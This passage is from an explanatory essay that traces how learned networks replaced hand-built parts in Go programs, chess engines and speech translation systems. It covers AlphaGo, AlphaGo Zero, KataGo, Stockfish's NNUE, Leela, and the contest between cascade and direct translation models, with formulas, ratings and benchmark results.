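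Monte Carlo tree search gets round the second problem by playing games to the end. The program builds a tree of moves and replies by repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. From the current position, it follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds it.
3. It plays the rest of the game very quickly, choosing random or nearly random moves for both sides. This is a playout.
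4. It records the result for every move on the path through the tree.

If the program runs 1,000 playouts and wins 60% of the 700 that start with one move and 50% of the 300 that start with another, it plays the first move.

Purely random playouts are poor evidence of who is winning, because neither side defends itself properly. Programmers therefore added knowledge of Go to the playouts and to the choice of moves within the tree. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs, used a large collection of stone patterns from expert games, each with a learned weight, and could predict 35% of experts' moves. Programs also had a fixed rule against filling their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. With this knowledge, programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

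### Networks that predicted the next move

In December 2014 two groups trained convolutional networks to predict the next move in games between strong human players. Clark and Storkey's network predicted 44.4% of moves correctly in one collection of games and 41.1% in another. The best earlier method they knew of had reached 41%. The network played its predicted moves without any search and consistently beat GNU Go, a traditional program that didn't use Monte Carlo search.

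*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported a 12-layer network that correctly predicted 55% of moves. Larger, deeper networks played much better. The smallest, with three layers, predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, while the 12-layer network won 97.2%. Against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program, the 12-layer network won 47% of games when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move and 11% when it had 100,000.

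Maddison and colleagues then put the network into a tree search. The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate 128 positions, and the search could run about 7,000 playouts in that time, so they let the search continue and added the network's move probabilities whenever they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, this hybrid beat the same network without search in 87% of games. Pachi had beaten the network by about the same margin, so the hybrid was probably close to Pachi's level, not clearly stronger.

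### AlphaGo

The clear win came less than a year later. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe DeepMind's AlphaGo, which put three learned components into the search:

- The policy network predicted expert moves. Its most accurate version was right 57% of the time.
- The playout policy, a much simpler formula, scored moves by matching small hand-specified patterns of stones. It was right only 24% of the time, but took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.
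- The value network looked at a position and estimated who would win.

When the value network learned from complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same winner. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million games and taking only one position from each. A second policy network played most of the moves in those games. It had started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

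This second network beat the first in more than 80% of games, yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the first. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the second network to concentrate on a single best one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes the result as surprising and not fully understood.

The search chose which move to explore next by adding two numbers:

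$$a = \arg\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + u(s,a)\big), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result so far of playing move $a$ in position $s$, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with an average result of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and nine visits scores 0.15. An untried move with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.20, so the search tries that one next.

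When the search reached a new position $s_L$, it evaluated the position twice and mixed the answers:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

Here $v_\theta(s_L)$ is the value network's estimate and $z_L$ is the result of one playout, both on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). DeepMind set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the network estimated 0.6 but the playout ended in a loss, the position's value was $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.2$. One playout is weak evidence of a position's value, but the search averaged thousands of these values.

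AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal games. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts missing, on a single machine with five seconds per move:

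| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Hand-made patterns in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the best rival | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with hand-made patterns and playouts, no deep networks | 1,457 |

Removing the playouts weakened the system more than removing the value network, so a reader in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that playouts would last. Removing the search weakened it more than any other single change. The policy network alone rated 1,373 points below the complete system and would have lost to Crazy Stone.

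The best network also depended on whether it was used with search. A larger, slower version that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board beat AlphaGo's usual policy network in 69% of games without search. With search, it won only 5% of games, because it took more than ten times as long per position.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The program never saw a human game, and its designers had removed most of the hand-made parts:

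| Part | AlphaGo, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | About 30 million positions | None |
| Playouts | To the end of the game, with hand-specified patterns | None |
| Networks | Separate policy and value networks | One network with two outputs |
| Inputs to the policy network | 48 layers of information about each point, such as possible captures | 17 layers: the stones over the last eight positions, and whose turn it is |
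| Rule against filling own eyes | Yes | No |
| Rules of Go | Supplied | Supplied |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes, in a simpler form |

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the search took over as the teacher. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually much better than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner, by minimising

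$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted winner, where $z$ is the real result and $v$ is the prediction. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move. The last term penalizes large weights. A better network improves the next round of search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

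After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

The match against Master is the fairer test of whether the hand-made parts still helped. Master used the same network design, search and learning method, but kept the hand-made inputs and playouts and began by learning from human games. These are the ratings at five seconds per move:

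| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, no search | 3,055 |

Removing the hand-made parts wasn't the main reason for the progress after the Lee Sedol match, since most of the improvement came while they were still in place. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network architecture added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Going from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, which removed the hand-made parts, added only 327, though it showed that they were no longer needed.

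The network without search was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full program. Taken literally, that gap means it would win about one game in 200,000. But it was only 89 points below the full 2015 system, which had needed 176 graphics processors, and more than 1,100 above Crazy Stone. In two years a single network had almost caught up with the old hybrid, but search still made the new program much stronger.

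### Is the search a hand-built part?

There is a good case that a network combined with tree search is still a hybrid. People wrote the formula for choosing which moves to explore and the rule for picking the final move, and training the network changes neither. The network turns a position into move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, but the search selects the move. The search also needs an exact simulator of the game, which DeepMind supplied in the form of the rules. Search adds over 2,000 Elo, so it is hardly a leftover like the coverage penalty in a translation system.

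The opposing view is that AlphaGo Zero counts as end-to-end learning because its search contains no knowledge of which moves or shapes are good. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring, and the board's shape and symmetries as what someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another game of the same general kind. The list doesn't include the search, and DeepMind soon used much the same method for chess in AlphaZero. Translation and speech recognition systems also search for good outputs, and people still call them end-to-end.

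AlphaGo Zero counts as a takeover by the threshold used for the other fields. One network, trained on one objective, replaced the hand-made patterns, playouts and two separate networks used before it. Learning took about two years to replace the hand-coded knowledge of Go. The threshold is lenient here, though, because learning has not replaced the hand-written tree search, which contributes much of the playing strength.

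### Programs in 2026

Strong Go programs still use search. KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns from self-play, changed from tree search to graph search in 2022. In August 2026 it switched its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the older ones. Its developers still rate networks in games with hundreds of playouts per move, and estimate that doubling the speed on the same hardware adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo.

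In July 2026 KataGo lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Both restrictions reduced the time KataGo had to search, so they would have had little effect on a network playing without search.

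The best available figures for such a network are from 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's network of the time at about 2,738 on a rating scale for human professionals, the level of a weak professional. Eight playouts per move raised the estimate to 3,063, and 512 raised it to 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. These last two estimates rely on games between KataGo's own networks, which can exaggerate differences. (They also use a different scale from DeepMind's ratings.)

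Today's networks are stronger, so 2,738 is probably too low for them. But in the same experiments, extra search helped weak and strong networks by similar amounts, so better networks had raised the level of play without making search less useful.

A neural network alone now does very well against a tree search without one, at least on a small board. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 9×9 Go, a tree search with evolved heuristics won only 9.6% of games against KataGo's network alone, even with 1,600 simulations per move.

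### The five dates

| Event | If search is a general method | If search is a hand-built part | Evidence and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | 2015 | 2015 | AlphaGo wins 494 of 495 games against other programs; 2014 if Maddison and colleagues' hybrid counts |
| End-to-end debut | 2017 | 2014 | AlphaGo Zero, or the first strong move-prediction networks playing without search |
| Crossover | 2017 | Not yet | AlphaGo Zero beats AlphaGo Master 89–11, but its network alone is far weaker |
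| Deployment | 2020 at the latest | Not yet | KataGo, which is free software rather than a public service |
| Hybrid exit | Unclear | Not yet | KataGo alone can't show when other programs dropped their hand-made parts |

If search counts as a general method, the crossover came two years after the hybrid's win, or three years counting from 2014. If it counts as a hand-built part, the crossover still hasn't happened after at least eleven years.

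## Chess: a learned evaluation inside a hand-written search

AlphaGo Zero overtook the hybrid that preceded it in Go, but in chess the hybrid came later. AlphaZero, which works much like AlphaGo Zero, beat the best hand-written chess program, and programs of its type later lost the lead to a hybrid, Stockfish. Stockfish is a free chess program (or "engine") whose developers added a small neural network to their hand-written search in August 2020. It has won every final of the main engine championship since then.

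### Alpha-beta search and the hand-tuned evaluation

A chess program can't look ahead to the end of most games, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates who is better in the positions it reaches. Until 2020, Stockfish made this estimate with a hand-written formula. The formula gave points for pieces and for other advantages, such as a safe king or healthy pawns, and expressed the total in pawns. Volunteers lent their computers to test every proposed change, often over tens of thousands of games against the previous version.

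Alpha-beta search assumes that each player picks their best move, and it skips moves that can't affect the result. Suppose White has two possible moves. The program has found that after the first, Black's best reply leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead. It then tries the second move and finds a reply that leaves White 3 pawns behind. Black might have an even better reply, but this one is enough to reject the move, so the program doesn't examine the others. "Alpha" is the score White can already be sure of, here 0.3, and "beta" is the equivalent for Black.

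If every position has $b$ legal moves and the program looks $d$ moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, a full search has to evaluate $b^d$ positions. Alpha-beta gives the same answer, and if it happens to try the best moves first it needs only

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

With 30 legal moves and a depth of eight, that is about 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion.

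The best order in which to search moves isn't known beforehand, so Stockfish uses hand-written rules to estimate it, such as trying good captures early. Other rules make it search unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of missing a good one. Its search therefore contains a lot of chess knowledge, unlike the Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero. This makes Stockfish a hybrid even if search itself counts as a general method.

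### AlphaZero's disputed win

Learned evaluations are much older than AlphaZero. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM created TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. The program picked the move that led to the position the network rated highest, and later versions also looked two or three moves ahead. It played nearly as well as the best human players. For the next 25 years, however, the strongest chess programs still used hand-written evaluations.

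DeepMind announced in December 2017 that AlphaZero had learned chess from self-play in a matter of hours and had beaten Stockfish 8 without losing a game. Chess programmers objected to the match conditions because Stockfish 8 was a year old and had very little memory for storing positions it had searched. The time per move was also fixed, so it could not spend longer on difficult decisions. DeepMind published results from a second match a year later.

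| | December 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |

AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong collection of prepared openings. The second match answered most of the objections, but the hardware was still hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish couldn't use. DeepMind also never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the match.

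In January 2018, volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that followed AlphaZero's published method and ran the self-play games on its supporters' computers. In its first season in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), it won one of 28 games in the lowest division. A year later it won the championship.

| TCEC final | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
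| Season 14, 2019 | Hand-written | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Season 15, 2019 | Hand-written | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Season 17, 2020 | Hand-written | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Season 18, 2020 | Hand-written | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Season 19, 2020 | Both | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Season 23, 2022 | Both | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| Season 26, 2024 | Network | 57 | 43 |
| Season 28, 2025 | Network | 57.5 | 42.5 |

*A selection of the finals between the two programs, each over 100 games.*

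Stockfish had no neural network yet when it beat Leela in Season 18, with 23 wins to 16. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* calls this a convincing victory. Before August 2020 the two designs were close to equal, and the lead changed hands. Since then, Leela has lost all nine of its finals against Stockfish.

### How NNUE works

The network that Stockfish adopted is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. YaneuraOu, one of the first shogi programs to use it, won the world computer championship in 2019. NNUE suits alpha-beta search because it takes advantage of how little successive positions in the search differ.

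Each input to the first chess version is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "the white king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". The king can stand on 64 squares, and so can each of the 10 kinds of other piece. There is also one unused entry for each king square, left over from shogi, so the total is 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs, according to Chess Programming Wiki. The network has one list of these inputs for each king, and its first layer turns each list into 256 numbers.

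Calculating one list's 256 numbers in the ordinary way would take about 10.5 million multiplications. But a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs in a list are "yes" at any time. The network stores a row of 256 weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each input. The result, called the accumulator, is a fixed starting row $\mathbf{b}$ plus the rows for the inputs that are currently "yes":

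$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} \mathbf{w}_i$$

When a piece moves, one input turns off and another turns on. The program doesn't need to add up all the rows again, as ICE Industrial AI's *NNUE* explains, because it can update the few that changed. Here is an invented example in which White moves a knight from g1 to f3, with three numbers in the accumulator instead of 256:

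| Step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator before the move | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| Subtract the row for "king e1, knight g1" | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Add the row for "king e1, knight f3" | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| **Accumulator after the move** | **13** | **−2** | **4** |

The program updates the black king's list in the same way, with different rows. A capture requires one more subtraction, for the captured piece. A king move takes more computation because it changes every input in that king's list, so the program has to rebuild that half of the accumulator. The later layers are small, with 32 numbers each in the original design, so the whole network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

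### From two evaluations to one

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* dates the change to 6 August 2020 and reports two large tests against the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo. With twice as much time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo over 40,000 games.

The network made the program slower but stronger, because its better estimates more than made up for the lost speed. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the new version at over 50 million positions per second, about half the speed of the traditional version.

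The hand-written evaluation had helped to train the network that replaced it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stockfish's network learned from the scores of an earlier version that used human chess knowledge. Those scores came from a search, so the network could learn to predict in one step what the old formula could calculate only with a search.

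The developers didn't remove the old formula immediately. That evening, one of them proposed using the network only when material was roughly equal, because the faster formula was good enough in lopsided positions. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo. Three days later, another change made the choice depend on the number of pawns as well, because positions with more pawns tend to be harder to evaluate (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*). Stockfish 12, released in September with both evaluations, was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

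By the summer of 2023 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. That release also added a second, smaller network, which took over evaluating lopsided positions. The developers removed the smaller network in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, because it played some of those positions badly.

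Some hand design has moved into the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. People still choose which facts about the position the network receives directly, although training determines how much each one matters.

Stockfish has also learned a great deal from Leela. The two teams worked together on the network for Stockfish 14 in 2021. For Stockfish 18, Stockfish's developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for Stockfish 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions. Some of the hybrid's lead therefore depends on knowledge from the more fully learned system, and Stockfish's small network can apply that knowledge much faster.

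### The tournaments of 2025 and 2026

Leela came third in TCEC's Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the final 59 to 41 against Reckless, a newer program. Reckless also combines alpha-beta search with NNUE, so both finalists were hybrids. In Chess.com's latest championships, from 2025 and 2026, Stockfish won at all three speeds, while Leela came fifth, fifth and ninth.

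Leela is still competitive in some events. It beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the TCEC Cup in January 2023, finished ahead of it in two other TCEC tournaments in 2024, and lost the November 2026 Cup final to it by only 12.5–11.5. But these were short matches or tournaments against many opponents, so they are weaker evidence of relative strength than the nine 100-game finals that Leela lost.

The hardware question from 2017 is still unresolved. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela mainly on graphics processors, and there is no neutral way to decide what amounts of each are equivalent. In Season 17, which Leela won, the organisers gave programs like Stockfish 88 processor cores and programs like Leela four graphics cards. A different allocation could have changed some of the closer results.

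### Chess without search

In a paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play without any search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single computer process about 8,864 days.

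They then trained transformers to predict the scores. To choose a move, the network estimates its side's chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs there.

A separate tournament between programs shows how much search still added:

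| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | – | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for each position | – | 2,935 |

*AlphaZero and Leela used their value networks in the first column and 400 simulations per move in the second.*

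The fourth row is the version of Stockfish that produced the training scores. It was rated 412 points above the network, so the network could expect to score about 9% against it. A position has about 30 legal moves, so Stockfish had roughly the same total thinking time in the last two rows. A single search that could divide its time freely among the moves was 224 rating points stronger than separate searches of every move, so the network didn't learn from Stockfish at its best.

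Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling it to 270 million added only 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the rest of the gap may require a better architecture or training method rather than a bigger network. Their network receives almost no information about earlier moves, so by itself it can't detect a draw by repetition.

Memorisation can't explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. The experiment shows that a network can gain much of the benefit of search, with the computation done in advance, during training. But the network learned from a program that searches, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can train such a player without one.

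Later work hasn't removed that dependence. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes networks built for Leela to play strongly rather than to imitate another engine. The largest could recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, and find the only move that reached a draw. It learned from data that earlier self-play runs had generated with search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another transformer, trained to choose moves without search, with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

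### Why the hybrid has lasted

Chess has exact rules, so a program can work out which position follows from any sequence of moves. If its evaluation doesn't show that a queen is about to be lost, searching two moves further will usually reveal the mistake. A speech recogniser can consider more candidate transcripts, but it can't play out the consequences of a transcript to find out whether it was correct.

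Simulating chess also takes very little compute. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second. In DeepMind's 2018 match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero showed that a large network can make up for searching fewer positions if its estimates are good enough, but NNUE greatly reduced that advantage in evaluation quality while keeping most of Stockfish's speed.

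Tournaments reward this combination because both players have a fixed amount of time. Ruoss and colleagues note that engine developers adapt their networks to give fast evaluations for a search, so these networks may not give the best evaluation of a single position. AlphaGo's designers faced the same choice when a larger network played better without search but much worse with it. Go probably differs from chess because a player has many more legal moves, so a fast search that is poor at choosing which moves to examine is much less useful.

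Some of Stockfish's success may come from extensive testing rather than its design. Its volunteers have used more than 20,900 years of processor time to test changes over more than 10 billion games. A system like AlphaZero might do better than Leela if a project put as much work into it. However, several other teams have now built hybrids that finish ahead of Leela, so the amount of testing is less likely to be the whole explanation.

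### The five dates

| Event | If search is a general method | If search is a hand-built part | Evidence and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | 2020 | 2017 | Stockfish's network beats its hand-written evaluation by about 90 Elo; or AlphaZero beats Stockfish 8, with 2018 or 2019 safer because of the disputed conditions |
| End-to-end debut | 2017 | 2024 at the latest | AlphaZero; or Ruoss and colleagues' network, though people had tried weaker networks without search before |
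| Crossover | Not yet | Not yet | Leela has beaten Stockfish with NNUE only in shorter events; networks without search are far weaker |
| Deployment | 2018 | Not yet | Leela is free software rather than a public service, and both Chess.com and Lichess offer Stockfish |
| Hybrid exit | Not yet | Not yet | Hybrids won the main tournaments of 2026 |

If search counts as a general method, the end-to-end system came almost three years before the winning hybrid, which has stayed ahead for six years. AlphaZero and Leela are also hybrids if search counts as a hand-built part, and in that case no end-to-end system has overtaken the hybrids in nine years, or seven counting from Leela's first championship. Learning has fully replaced only the hand-written evaluation, which was removed three years after the network first beat it.

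## Speech translation: chains of neural models against single models

Neural networks have performed all the main steps of speech translation since about 2016, but researchers still disagree about whether one network should replace the usual two. In the older design, the cascade, a recogniser produces a transcript and a second model translates it. The main hand-designed part is this link between the two models. Direct models, which skip the transcript, had roughly caught up with cascades by 2021. Cascades then pulled ahead again, and by 2026 the best systems of both kinds were close in performance.

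### The case for each design

Many cascades also have a small step between the two models that restores punctuation and capital letters. To produce a spoken translation, a third model turns the text into speech, as *Direct Speech to Speech Translation* (2025) describes. A direct model works much like an attention-based speech recogniser, except that its output text is in another language.

The cascade's best-known weakness is error propagation. The translator treats the transcript as correct, so it translates the recogniser's mistakes too. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021), in *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, give the example of a speaker who hesitated while saying "to the Egyptian government". A cascade turned this into the German for "the eruptive government". Suppose its recogniser had given these (invented) probabilities:

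| Transcript | Probability | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| to the eruptive government | 0.40 | *an die eruptive Regierung* |
| to the Egyptian government | 0.35 | *an die ägyptische Regierung* |
| to the, er, Egyptian government | 0.25 | *an die ägyptische Regierung* |

If $s$ is the sound, $x$ a transcript and $y$ a translation, the cascade makes two separate choices:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x P(x \mid s), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid \hat{x})$$

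It picks "eruptive", the most probable transcript, and the translator never learns that there was any doubt. A system that considered every transcript would instead choose

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid s)$$

With one translation per transcript, "Egyptian" has the highest total probability, at 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The recogniser's probabilities favoured the right translation, but the cascade discarded that information when it chose one transcript. Engineers can keep it by passing several candidate transcripts to the translator. According to Bentivogli and colleagues, the best cascades of 2021 instead used translators trained on text with recognition errors, an approach that is simpler to build and maintain.

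A direct model estimates $P(y \mid s)$ without choosing a transcript first, but it can still misrecognize speech. One direct model translated "big, scary guys" into Spanish as "the boys of Big Kerry".

A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, stress and pauses. When a speaker said "Photos like this: construction going on", the cascade's Italian translation meant "photos like this construction", while the direct model kept the break after "this". Running two models in sequence can add delay. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) points out that many languages have no written form, so a cascade may be unable to transcribe them.

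The cascade's main advantage is that its two parts can be trained without recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019), a direct model beat a matching cascade only when both had the full training set. In *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020) found that a cascade scored up to 5.1 BLEU higher than a direct model from German into English, with the same data and components of the same design.

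Engineers can also improve or replace each part of a cascade separately. *SpeechT* (2025) gives the example of adding a translation model for legal or medical language. It also lists better quality in production as an advantage of cascades.

### How the gap closed by 2021

Researchers published the first direct models, which translate speech with a single model, in 2016 and 2017. Direct models first entered IWSLT, a yearly evaluation of speech translation systems, in 2018. That year, the best cascade, or chain of models, led the best direct model by 7.4 BLEU points in translation from English into German. The lead fell to 1.6 points in 2019.

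In 2020 the teams could use the organisers' segments of the recordings or split the recordings themselves. The cascade led by 1.0 BLEU with the organisers' segments, but the direct model led by 0.24 BLEU when teams made their own.

Some of this progress depended on the cascade's parts. Researchers built direct models from networks already trained for recognition or translation, and used text translation systems to create more training pairs of recordings and translations.

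Bentivogli and colleagues then tested whether any difference remained. They built a cascade and a direct model with the same basic technology, and both did about as well on English–German as the winner of the 2020 evaluation. Professional translators corrected each system's output for 550 segments of English TED talks in each of three languages. Fewer corrections mean a better translation:

| Translation from English into | Cascade, edits per 100 words | Direct, edits per 100 words |
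|---|---|---|
| German | 28.7 | 30.2 |
| Spanish | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Italian | 25.7 | 26.1 |

Only the Spanish difference was statistically significant. The two designs made somewhat different mistakes. The cascade misrecognized speech more often, with 147 such errors in German against 103 for the direct model, 190 against 148 in Spanish and 169 against 156 in Italian. These counts may understate the direct model's errors, because it produces no transcript to check. The direct model left out more words in all three languages, for example 128 against 96 in the Italian sample.

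Specialists who already knew both systems' output also tried to tell the translations apart. For Spanish and Italian, they correctly identified at most four out of ten blocks of sentences. They identified six or seven for German, because the direct model kept closer to English word order. A simple automatic classifier was right about 80% of the time when given 20 sentences, so the translations differed in consistent ways that people mostly didn't notice.

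Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the gap between cascades and direct models had closed, but warned that the result might not hold for more distant languages or specialised subjects. A crossover requires direct models to beat cascades, not just match them. In subtitling, *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) reports that a direct model beat a cascade trained on the same data on every language pair tested. But that cascade translated each block of a caption separately, so a badly placed break could cut off words the translation model needed.

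*Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* still describes cascades as the best systems for translating finished recordings, citing the 2022 and 2023 IWSLT evaluations. In simultaneous translation, where the system translates while the person is still talking, cascades and single models were competitive with each other.

### Large language models restart the contest

Large language models then became strong translators, and either design could use them. *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) describes adding a language model to a cascade as another step, or connecting it to a speech encoder inside an end-to-end model, often called a speech LLM.

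Adding a language model to a cascade is easier than building a speech LLM, because the language model already reads text, while a speech LLM needs further training to connect sound to the language model. This probably helped cascades recover their lead. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* that cascades again outperformed direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 IWSLT evaluations, especially cascades that combined strong speech models with language models.

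A cascade can benefit quickly from a new language model. In *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) kept their recogniser from the previous year and replaced the translator with Qwen 3.5, an openly available language model. This raised their score on English–German talks from 86.9 to 91.1 at about the same delay. The score is from xCOMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality.

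Papi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 12 cascades, six speech LLMs and four older speech models without an LLM. The tests covered 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs, all into or out of English. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech LLMs matched or beat them in several settings. The older models did worse than both, so having a strong language model somewhere in the system seems to matter more than whether the system writes a transcript.

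Native speakers also rated one strong system of each type on 60 items per language pair:

| Language pair | Cascade | Speech LLM | Older direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | **85.2** | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Spanish | 80.3 | 84.2 | **89.6** |
| English to Italian | 78.6 | **79.2** | 78.9 |
| English to Chinese | **76.0** | 72.8 | 54.9 |
| English to Dutch | 63.5 | **68.0** | 67.8 |
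| German to English | **84.0** | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Spanish to English | **94.8** | 94.4 | 89.9 |
| Italian to English | **90.4** | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| **Average** | **81.7** | 80.4 | 78.3 |

*Human ratings from Papi and colleagues; the highest score in each row is in bold.*

The cascade came first in five of the eight language pairs, including all three into English. Several of the leads are too small to mean much with only 60 items.

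These systems contain different language models, which makes it hard to tell how much the design matters. So Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni, a speech LLM, with four cascades built around a text model from the same Qwen3 family. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of these cascades on five of seven measures. But the largest difference in either direction was 1.4 xCOMET points, and in research that Papi and colleagues cite, human raters agree with a 2-point difference about 90% of the time. With similar language models, the two designs performed almost equally well, with a slight advantage for the single model.

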